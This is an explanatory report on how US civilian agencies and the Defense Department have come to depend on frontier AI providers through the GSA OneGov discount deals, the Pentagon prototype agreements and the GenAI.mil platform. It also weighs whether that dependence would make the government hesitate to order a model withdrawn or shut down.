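# Governments and militaries as dependent customers of frontier AI providers

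## How a government comes to depend on an AI provider, and what a shutdown order would be

Since 2025 the United States government has become a large customer of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A provider is a company that develops such a model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Civilian agencies use these providers' models to draft, summarise and answer questions, and the Defense Department has built some of them into military and intelligence work. The government can also withdraw a model from its own staff, and sometimes from other customers. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials would have to decide whether to withdraw a tool that their colleagues use every day.

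The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI of all kinds between 2023 and 2024. In May 2026, an official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, said that its discounted deals had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). That figure includes everyone with access, so it doesn't measure how many people use the tools or how much would go wrong if they lost them.

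### From the provider to the desk

The provider usually keeps the model it trains and sells agencies access over a network, so an agency has no copy it could run itself. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that most of the contracts were for services, though many of the purchases involved older kinds of AI such as image recognition. Providers of frontier models can keep even more control. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026), reports that OpenAI describes its 2026 agreement with the Defense Department as cloud-only, with the company keeping control of access and monitoring.

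A provider that runs the model can also change it, so an office that tested its procedures on one version may soon be working with another. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had clearance under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). GSA's March 2026 draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days with a major new version before removing the old one. GSA later revised that draft and made a final clause mandatory for new contracts from October 19 (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

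Another company often stands between the provider and the agency. It may be a cloud company such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service offers other firms' models, or a contractor such as Palantir, which puts a model inside its own software. The lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out that GSA's June version of the clause had to cover developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of whom have no direct contract with the government. Tillipman explains that, because of these layers, the terms governing how a model may be used can be in a private agreement between the provider and the contractor, which the agency never signed.

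Staff at the end of this chain either type into a chat tool or use ordinary software that calls on the model in the background. GSA's USAi platform is a chat tool that offers agencies several companies' models. Background use is harder to track. GAO describes maintenance-tracking software that GSA bought, to which the vendor had added a chatbot GSA never asked for. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, note that Anthropic's model Claude runs beneath Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, all common in federal offices. They add that nobody can reliably tell code written with Claude's programming tool from code written by people. Such code is weaker evidence of dependence than the use of Claude in these products, because finished code keeps running without Claude.

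### Three degrees of dependence

A hypothetical office has 40 caseworkers who decide flood relief claims. It receives 400 claims a week, each caseworker can decide ten a week, and the law allows 30 days to decide each claim.

At first the model is a **convenience**. Caseworkers use a chat tool to tidy up their letters. If it suddenly became unavailable, the letters would take longer and read worse, but the office would still decide 400 claims a week.

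A year later the model is a **tool built into procedures**. The case software sends every claim to the model, which extracts the figures from receipts and surveyors' reports and writes the summary that a caseworker uses to decide the claim. Losing the model now breaks this procedure, and the office has to either bring back the old forms or test another model on past claims, get it through security approval and retrain the staff. Work slows for some weeks, but the office recovers because it still has 40 people who know how to read a file.

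Then the budget shrinks. With the summaries, a caseworker can decide 20 claims a week, so the office lets half its people go, and the remaining 20 still clear all 400. If the model disappears now, they can decide only 200 claims a week, and the queue grows by 200 a week. A claim that arrives 30 days after the loss waits 30 days, and every later claim misses the legal deadline. The office has reached **operational dependence**, meaning it cannot do some of its work to the needed standard, or in time, without a given product. It became dependent by cutting the staff who could manage without the software, which has not changed since the year before.

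At least one official has described a move in this direction. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, who told a conference that his department lacked the staff to keep a person overseeing AI tasks: "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to run alone only on well-defended networks, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people involved. This is one manager's view of where things are heading, and it does not establish that any function at the department already fails without a model.

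A customer's dependence on a given product rises with the switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing it with another. If a rival's model could write the flood office's summaries by next Monday, the office depends on having some model but hardly at all on its present provider. Some of the difficulty of switching is technical. Tillipman, whom FedScoop also interviewed, thinks that under the discounted deals more of it comes from habit, because people have set up their projects and routines in one tool and will not move. She said she would cry if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Caution can also make switching harder. An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration said at the conference where Rojas spoke that his agency deliberately uses only specific models so that it can trust their output.

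Since April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget has had a rule, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, telling agencies to attend to data portability and interoperability to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The rule addresses switching between vendors, but it would do little for an office that has cut half its caseworkers and needs a model, whichever vendor supplies it.

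### Three kinds of order

People use "shutdown" for measures that differ a great deal in what they cost the government that gives them.

A **stop-use order** is a government's instruction to its own agencies and contractors to stop using a product, as when the US government ordered Claude off federal systems in February 2026. The provider continues to serve everyone else. The government has to pay to switch the affected offices to something else and find any other software that contains the product. It can ease both tasks by allowing months for the change or by exempting the offices that would suffer most, but each exemption leaves the supposed danger in place where the product is used most.

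A **withdrawal order** makes a provider take a model away from some or all of its customers, while other models remain on sale. The main example is the export-control order of June 2026 that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. If the order exempts federal agencies, most of the loss falls on private customers, and the government is affected through their complaints and through contractors who used the model on its behalf. If the order covers agencies too, they must switch to another model at short notice.

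A **halt order** would make one or more providers stop running or training frontier models. No government has given one. A halt to training alone would leave the flood office with its current model but without future improvements. A halt to running models would take that model away, and if the order covered every provider, it would take away the substitutes too. The switching cost would then no longer measure the loss, because there would be nothing comparable to switch to. Such an order would also be hard to carry out. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that frontier AI has no single centre of control, so a government would have to get several companies to comply at once, and it has no direct authority over those abroad.

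### The argument for hesitation

Goodwin and Salem come close to this argument when they write that the government would have been "ill-positioned to respond" if Claude really had been the security risk the Defense Department said it was. They are writing about democratic accountability in general, but their reasoning can also be applied to shutdown orders.

1. The government is a provider's customer and also its overseer.
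2. An order against the provider's model would harm the government's own operations.
3. That harm is immediate, while the danger that the order is meant to avert is uncertain.
4. So the government delays the order, or grants exceptions that keep the model running where its offices need it most.

Each step of this argument can fail. The department that would lose its model may not be the one that signs the shutdown order, and the argument works only if the model's users have a say in the decision, as they do when the Defense Department rules on its own suppliers. The second premise is nearly false when the model is a convenience and plainly true when an office depends on it to operate. The third describes a danger that experts warn of, but after an accident the danger may be as visible as the disruption.

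If cutting off a model overnight would leave flood victims unpaid, a two-week delay might be the right decision. Delay is worrying when the model is dangerous enough to justify the loss, but officials hold back because the loss would fall on them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies a version of this argument to the whole industry, asking whether frontier AI companies are too big to fail. Under its account, a government rescue would require a catastrophe large enough to set off an emergency response, and an industry that seems so critical to the economy or national security that the government is willing, or forced, to support it. Help could come as favourable loans or contracts. The paper is about companies taking less care because they expect a rescue, rather than governments failing to shut them down. But a government that would rescue a provider because it needs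 the provider's services has the same reason not to close it.

### The counter-argument

The United States government has power over each of its AI suppliers because it is a large customer and has several to choose from. GAO reports that the Army turned down a proposal for AI targeting software in its XM-30 combat vehicle, priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in all. Under ordinary procurement rules, the government may also end a contract for its own convenience, even if the contractor is not at fault. By February 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had retired two of the 13 AI tools that GAO studied, one for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images and one for drafting disaster plans. The Department of Veterans Affairs had given up a third tool in 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost.

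These examples are mostly easy cases. The veterans' tool never entered regular use, and the Army was refusing software for a vehicle still in development. The two sides disagree about whether a buyer keeps its power once its offices have built their work around the product. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, told a webinar in August 2026 that the government loses leverage when agencies buy separately and regains it when they buy as one. Tillipman, in a paper that FedScoop quotes, replies that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". Both could be right if Stanton's claim applies to prices when an agency first buys and Tillipman's to what happens a year later.

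The other half of the counter-argument is that dependence gives a government a motive to act. If one company could interrupt its operations, a government has good reason to bring in a second supplier or expel the first. In Tillipman's reading, the Defense Department accepted the structure of its agreement with OpenAI because that structure removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model in the middle of an operation. But she also relays a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. In that case, dependence would lead the government to act forcefully to keep the model running, which shows that a government can have great power over a provider and still be very unwilling to go without its model.

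### What would count as evidence

Exemptions and long deadlines for the offices that depend most on a model would support the argument that dependence makes a government hesitate to order a shutdown, especially if officials cite the harm to their own work. A better test would compare two models that look equally dangerous, one deeply integrated into government systems and one barely used there, and see whether the government treats the first more leniently. A shutdown order that is issued promptly and covers the government's own operationally dependent offices would be evidence against the argument. Evidence for the counter-argument would include agencies replacing a model in weeks without much loss, providers conceding terms to keep federal business, and officials naming dependence as their reason for acting against a provider.

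Much of what governments have done is consistent with either view. Goodwin and Salem take the six months that agencies had to phase out Claude as a sign that the security concern was never serious, but agencies may have needed that long to replace a widely used product. Quick action wouldn't prove that the concern was serious, because a government may move fast against a company over a quarrel that has little to do with danger.

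The record is also skewed towards orders that officials gave, because those leave documents and lawsuits behind. Orders that officials discussed and dropped would show hesitation, but they may leave no record. GAO found that none of the four agencies it studied systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, including discontinued ones. According to *Who Can Say No?*, defence and intelligence systems are the least likely to have a public record.

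## The OneGov agreements: frontier models for a dollar or less per agency

Civilian agencies can buy AI chat tools for their staff through GSA. GSA says it oversees more than $126 billion in products and services on federal contracts.

Agencies make some of these purchases through the Multiple Award Schedule, which MeriTalk, a federal technology trade publication, describes as a long-term, government-wide contract for buying commercial goods and services from pre-approved vendors. GSA checks each company and settles the main terms once, so agencies can order under those terms, often from a reseller, without negotiating their own contracts. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT joined the schedule in August 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

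A product on the schedule is easy to order but may still be expensive. OneGov, which GSA began in 2025, is meant to lower prices by having GSA bargain with software makers on behalf of the whole government. GSA struck nearly two dozen deals in about nine months. Agency technology chiefs interviewed for FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* praised the programme, though there was also confusion about how it worked.

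### The offers of 2025

OpenAI made the first offer. In August 2025 GSA announced that any participating federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, for $1. OpenAI also included staff training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models.

Anthropic matched the price the same month and offered it to more of the government. GSA's published terms covered the executive branch and, subject to their own approval, Congress and the courts, for up to a year. Agencies could choose the ordinary enterprise product or Claude for Government, which meets the strict FedRAMP High security standard and so can handle sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic also promised technical help with building Claude into agencies' "productivity and mission workflows". Some later news reports give the price as $1 per user, but GSA announced it as $1 per agency.

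Google charged $0.47 per agency for a larger bundle. The agreement, which GSA (2025) announced in late August, included the Gemini models, a search tool for an agency's own files, the research assistant NotebookLM, and image and video generation. It also let federal workers create AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one.

Four more companies joined by November. Microsoft's agreement made its Copilot assistant free for up to 12 months, but only for agencies on G5, a licence with extra security features (GSA, 2025). Meta already gave away its Llama models, so GSA (2025) checked that they met federal requirements instead of negotiating a price. GSA (2025) called its agreement for xAI's Grok the cheapest and longest so far. Perplexity, a search and research service, sold to agencies directly, which GSA (2025) presented as a first for a frontier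 AI platform.

The table gives the terms as first announced. GSA's announcements contain little about data, so the Claude entry draws on a purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, and the Microsoft entry draws on Windows Central's *Inside Microsoft’s massive AI agreement with the U.S* for the waiver of egress fees, the charges for moving data out of Microsoft's data centres.

| Company | Price | Duration | Products covered | Data and security terms |
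|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 1 year | ChatGPT Enterprise | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | Up to 1 year | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | FedRAMP High for the government version; no training on data in the enterprise version |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Gemini, NotebookLM, enterprise search, image and video tools, AI agents | FedRAMP High cloud products; data privacy features |
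| Microsoft | Copilot free for G5 customers | Up to 12 months; some other discounts up to 36 months | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with discounts on cloud and security products | No egress fees |
| Meta | Free | No end date announced | Llama models | Agencies control where they process and store data |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | Subscriptions aligned with federal security standards available as an upgrade |
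| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Enterprise Pro for Government | Optional links to agency systems such as Outlook and SharePoint |

Several of these prices were an entry point to more expensive products. Copilot was free only to agencies that already paid for a G5 licence. An agency that wanted higher usage limits on Grok had to upgrade. Google's offer built on an earlier deal that discounted its office software by 71%.

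### After the trial year

The first offers began to run out in the summer of 2026, and their end dates changed. *OneGov Initiative*, a sales page for Claude from the reseller Carahsoft, gave 10 August 2026 as the last day of the $1 price. Carahsoft's guide to Google's deal, *New! Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, gave 30 September, although GSA had announced that offer as valid through 2026. By early September, all three offers were due to expire at the end of the month, and *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) found no public plan for what would follow.

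OpenAI settled first, in an agreement that GSA announced in September. It runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and gives agencies 50% off the price of tokens. A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one, and providers charge for both the tokens a user sends and those the model writes back. The agreement has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment, and state, local and tribal governments may buy on the same terms.

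Anthropic took longer, extending the $1 price to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Four days before that deadline, GSA announced a 40% discount on tokens, again with no minimum purchase. Anthropic was still fighting the Defense Department in court (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Civilian agencies had to stop using Claude earlier in the year but had resumed by then. The price list on GSA's *Buy SI* ("super intelligence") page now shows the Claude discount lasting until January 2029.

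Google extended its trial price for Gemini in September and again in November, this time to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA lists Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25 until March 2027. An agency can therefore still get Gemini for less than a dollar, while it pays by the token for ChatGPT or Claude.

GSA's own platform, USAi, also went from free to paid. It opened in August 2025, and a year later GSA began to charge a platform fee and pass on the cost of usage. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argued in October that agencies still get good value because GSA does the "boring" work of buying and testing, which saves each agency months of security approvals and repeated pilots (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). He also described USAi as moving from small pilots to broader "operational use".

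The discount announced for the OpenAI agreement is half off the list price, so what agencies pay can rise if list prices do, although GSA describes the agreement as more than two years of stable pricing. If OpenAI released a model at twice the price of the last one, an agency that switched to it would pay twice as much per token, even with the full discount.

### A worked example

Take an agency with 10,000 staff. Under the 2025 offers it paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT, or $10,000 if the news reports of a per-user price for Claude are right. Its bill under payment by use depends on who uses the model and for what, so the figures below rest on assumptions chosen for illustration:

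- The list price is $5 per million tokens sent in and $25 per million tokens written back, for both companies, with no further discount for text the model has already processed.
- The working year has 220 days.
- 4,000 staff use the chat tool, each making ten requests a day, with 2,000 tokens in and 500 out per request.
- Another 500 staff run AI agents on long tasks. An agent rereads its files at many steps, so each of these people uses 5 million tokens in and 200,000 out per day.

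The chat users make 8.8 million requests a year, which use 17.6 billion input tokens, costing $88,000, and 4.4 billion output tokens, costing $110,000. The 500 people with agents use 550 billion input tokens, costing $2.75 million, and 22 billion output tokens, costing $550,000.

| | List price | OpenAI, 50% off | Anthropic, 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 chat users | $198,000 | $99,000 | $118,800 |
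| 500 people running agents | $3,300,000 | $1,650,000 | $1,980,000 |
| **Total for a year** | **$3,498,000** | **$1,749,000** | **$2,098,800** |

The agency goes from paying a dollar to paying about $1.7 million with OpenAI, or $175 for each member of staff. Five per cent of the staff account for 94% of the bill. Different assumptions would change the total a good deal, but heavy users would dominate it under most of them. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester whom Wilkinson quotes, also warns that "a small group of power users" drives most of the cost. GSA cautions that usage costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits. A limit works well for chat, but if an office has built the model into a procedure, that procedure stops when the month's money runs out.

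The size of an agency's bill is a poor guide to how much it depends on a model. The hypothetical flood relief office, which cut its caseworkers from 40 to 20 because a model summarised the files, handles 20,800 claims a year. If each claim takes 50,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, the office would pay $6,240 a year at the same list prices, or $3,120 after OpenAI's discount. It can't meet its legal deadlines without the model. If the discounted price rose tenfold, the office would almost certainly pay, because the bill would be about $31,000, far less than the salaries of 20 caseworkers.

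### How many people use the tools

GSA's figure for federal employees with expanded access to AI tools had risen to roughly 3.5 million by September 2026. In August, FedScoop made the stronger claim that millions of federal employees "have been using" ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under the deals, but GSA's announcements don't include a count of active users.

The best-documented case of wide deployment is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which made Claude available to all its workers in December 2025, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026). This too describes access rather than use. Usage-based payment should make actual use easier to see, because each agency now has a financial reason to track how many tokens its offices consume, which it lacked under the flat price of 47 cents.

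Even accurate token counts would not measure how much the government depends on these models. In the worked example, the 500 people running agents use about 500 times as many tokens as the flood office, yet the agency might manage well without the agents.

### Do nominal prices buy lock-in?

Critics see the deals as a familiar sales method, in which a company gives its product away, staff organise their work around it, and leaving is too much trouble by the time the company charges the real price. ProPublica compares the deals to Microsoft's earlier free upgrades for federal customers. The worry is greatest if an agency agreed to the trial without securing the later price or the right to take its work elsewhere, because it has less bargaining power once its staff rely on the tool.

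GSA's first defence is that agencies save money. It credits OneGov with about $1.68 billion in savings, including $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. The AI savings work out to $400 for each of 3.5 million employees. The announcement doesn't explain how GSA calculated the figure. If it is the gap between list price and nominal price for everyone with access, it includes many subscriptions that agencies would never have bought at full price. OneGov forecasts also call for some caution. When GSA announced the Microsoft agreement in 2025, it projected first-year savings of $3.1 billion from that deal alone, nearly twice what it has since claimed for the whole programme.

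A discount of $1.4 billion is also revenue the providers chose to forgo. They may have done so partly out of goodwill or for publicity, but at least some of them probably hoped to earn it back.

GSA also defends the deals by saying that no single company can take over. It told Fortune (2025) that it kept the deals short to prevent one model from dominating. Officials also told MeriTalk they wanted to avoid "OEM creep", the gradual spread of one manufacturer's products through an agency's systems. When the OpenAI renewal came out, Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new tools before committing to a long purchase. On this view, an agency that disliked ChatGPT could let it lapse after the trial year. Birgit Smeltzer, another GSA official, told an audience in August 2026 that the agency was looking at which offers made sense and which "may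 not have taken flight so much", as Will reported.

Both renewals run for more than two years, which weakens the point about short terms. But neither has a minimum spend, so an agency that wants to leave OpenAI in March can stop using its models. As far as the published terms show, the contracts do little to keep an agency from leaving, and if anything does, it is the routines its staff have built.

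In October 2026, as the $1 price neared its end, HHS said it would award Anthropic a contract without competition and hold a broader competition for AI tools afterwards. The purpose was to keep Claude running for its workforce, according to *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026). HHS preferred to pay for Claude, which its staff already had, even though Gemini was on sale that week for 47 cents per agency, with FedRAMP High security.

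The critics would predict this, but a sensible department might do the same if it thought Claude was the better product, or if it didn't want to move everyone to Gemini in November and perhaps move them again after the competition. The competition will be a better test. GSA's confidence in a market of several vendors will look justified if Anthropic has to cut its price or loses the work, but not if HHS writes requirements that only the existing tool can easily meet.

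There are also fewer independent alternatives than vendors. Perplexity's platform runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own, so an agency that bought it as a backup for Claude would lose part of that backup if Anthropic's models became unavailable. USAi has a similar limit, although an agency could at least switch to another company's model there.

### The rules on portability

In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, a rule against dependence on a single vendor. It calls for portability, which means a customer can take its data out in a form another product can use, and interoperability, which means products from different companies can work together.

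An agency that switches chat tools could lose months of work even if it keeps all its files. Its documents are easy to move and are usually stored elsewhere anyway. Saved conversations, instructions that staff have tuned to one model, and links to other software are harder to move. The agents that Google's offer lets federal workers create are harder still, because an agent built on one company's tools may need to be rebuilt on another's.

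GSA's announcements for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all describe the deals as supporting M-25-22. On portability they differ widely:

- **Meta** comes closest to the aim of the rule. An agency can download Llama and run it on computers it controls, so it keeps working even if Meta withdraws the product. GSA said at the time that open models would "reduce reliance on closed providers".
- **Microsoft** removed one direct cost of leaving when it waived egress fees, and it promised substantial discounts on Copilot after the free year.
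- **Google**'s announcement names interoperability among agencies' systems as a benefit, without details.
- **OpenAI** and **Anthropic** offered trials whose announcements contain nothing on exporting conversations or custom tools, and no price for the second year.

Press releases leave out most of a contract's terms, and the full terms may give agencies stronger rights. On the public record, the 2025 offers fit the part of the rule about having a choice of vendors better than the part about being able to leave one. The renewals helped by specifying agencies' discounts until the end of 2028 or later, but agencies had already relied on the tools for a year before they learned what a second year would cost.

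GSA's contract clause for AI, mandatory in new contracts since October 2026, is the natural place for such rights. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected in August that the revised draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Excluding it would remove another safeguard, because open-source models are the only ones on the OneGov list that an agency can keep running without the provider's consent.

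OneGov probably makes it easier for agencies to comply with a stop-use order against one company. Replacement products are already on the schedule, several have security clearance, and an agency can order one without a new negotiation. The rest of the work of switching falls to the offices that use the model, and a purchasing agreement can do little to reduce it.

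## The Defense Department's frontier AI contracts and the GenAI.mil platform

The Defense Department made its own agreements with frontier providers weeks before the first OneGov offers. OpenAI received an award in June 2025. On 14 July the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In December the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. In 2026 it arranged to put several companies' models on its classified networks.

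### What the 2025 awards bought

A ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, but the sum it has legally committed, or "obligated", can be far smaller. According to the contract database HigherGov, the department obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI at the time of the award, 1% of the ceiling, and the same amount to Anthropic. Further money depends on options, which let the department buy more work later. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the four awards total $800 million only if the department exercises every option, which it may never do.

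The awards are prototype other transaction agreements, which Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* describes as flexible but legally binding, used to fund research and prototypes, and free of some of the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. They are hard for outsiders to track because they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, as Jack Poulson explains.

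HigherGov's entry for OpenAI, last updated in March 2026, listed total obligations of $2.0 million nine months into the agreement. The entry may be incomplete, since it gives the agreement's maximum value as $1,999,999, although the ceiling is $200 million, and OpenAI had signed two expanded versions the month before the update. The department has probably spent much less than the headline sums, but outsiders can't determine how much less.

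The companies were to build prototypes. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", meaning work done by AI agents, and that OpenAI planned work on purchasing data and cyber defence. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. It reports that the prototypes were for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and that they became the basis of tools the department now runs on classified networks.

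The contracts also made the companies advisers. The department could brief them on missions and threats, and they would comment on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own products' risks is a conflict of interest. That reliance matters for shutdown orders, because officials deciding whether a model was too dangerous to keep would get some of their evidence from the company that sells it.

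OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 covers classified networks and lets the company place engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. If the government dropped OpenAI, an office that relied on those engineers to keep its system working would lose them along with the model. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell who may monitor or interrupt the model.

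The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document, which refers to "OpenAI Mission Models" built for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was a draft and that the company had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Whatever the final wording, a model adapted to one customer's work is harder to replace than a standard commercial one, because a rival has to repeat the adaptation.

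### GenAI.mil and its users

The Defense Department, now called the Department of War in official documents, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff they could use it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, promised AI on three million desktops by the end of that week (DefenseScoop, 2025). Within two months, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*).

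OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but ChatGPT and Grok did not go live there until 31 August. The department had also planned to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Most of the known uses are office work. The military version of ChatGPT offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom GPTs, which are saved versions of the chatbot with their own instructions. Staff can use custom GPTs for repeated chores such as travel forms. One defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Officials have also boasted of using the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). OpenAI and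 the department told Nextgov that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat.

The number of GenAI.mil users has grown fast. The platform passed one million within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and MeriTalk reported that it had reached 1.7 million by the end of August. Both figures count everyone who had ever used it. In late September the department's top AI officer said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If the August and September figures are right, at least 300,000 people first used the platform in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

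These figures don't measure how much people use GenAI.mil. By May 2026, 1.3 million users had sent just over 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts each in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). At one prompt a day, that many people would send 57 million prompts in 38 days, so he was probably counting everyone who had ever used the platform. Two weeks later, CDAO said 1.6 million people had used it.

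Some people do use it heavily. At a defence conference in September 2026, one official said staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another official there complained that "There's no API access to GenAI.mil" and that users could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. The second official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Both spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026) for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

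An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The hypothetical flood relief office in the first section needs one because its case software sends every claim to the model automatically. If GenAI.mil has no API, an office can't build that kind of procedure on it. People would have to copy text in and out themselves, and they could stop doing so without breaking any other system.

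The complaint about agents conflicts with the department's account. In May it said staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and in July it was training sailors in Hawaii to build them. The accounts may differ because these agents work only inside the platform, on documents users supply, while the official wanted agents that could act in email and other software. If so, the platform is widely used but barely connected to the systems the department works in. That could change, since the department has said it will add more features to ChatGPT over time.

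### Why classified networks have fewer substitutes

The department assigns Impact Levels to its cloud systems based on how sensitive their data is. GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest level for sensitive unclassified information. IL6 is for information classified up to secret. IL7 is a semi-official name for the most restricted systems, including those that hold top-secret material, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

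An analyst can't paste a secret file into the ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, because the model has to run in an environment approved for secret data. A former defence official told Nextgov that building such an environment is "arduous" even for GenAI.mil. Engineers must find computing power, track each user's permissions and assemble the data the model will draw on. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

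The GenAI.mil version of ChatGPT opened more than six months after work on it began in February 2026. In June, an OpenAI official still expected it to open in early July, almost two months before it did. Grok was due in early 2026, according to Grant's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*, but arrived about half a year late.

These delays mean that a government with contracts with several suppliers may have only one available on a particular network. In February 2026 the department used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in unclassified settings, but Claude was the only frontier model on its classified systems (Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026)). *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes this largely to Anthropic having joined its models to Palantir's software, which already had approval for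 classified work. Its rivals had the same kind of $200 million award but no such partner. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*).

Higher levels don't always take longer, though. By September, Michael was saying that all the Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". If that is right, rival models were running in some classified software before ChatGPT and Grok opened on GenAI.mil. The department had an urgent reason to switch, and Palantir already had an approved environment for the new models. Six months is therefore a poor guide to how long a replacement must take in such conditions.

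### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

The department had begun signing up Anthropic's rivals for classified work in February. xAI reached a deal that month, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), and OpenAI signed its amendment on 27 February. Google's deal became public in late April (Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*). The table lists these dates alongside the dates each company's model arrived on GenAI.mil.

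| Model | 2025 award | Live on GenAI.mil (unclassified) | Agreement for classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | July | 9 December 2025 | Reported in April 2026 |
| ChatGPT | June | 31 August 2026 | 27 February 2026 |
| Grok | July | 31 August 2026 | February 2026 |
| Claude | July | Not added | Already in use through Palantir |

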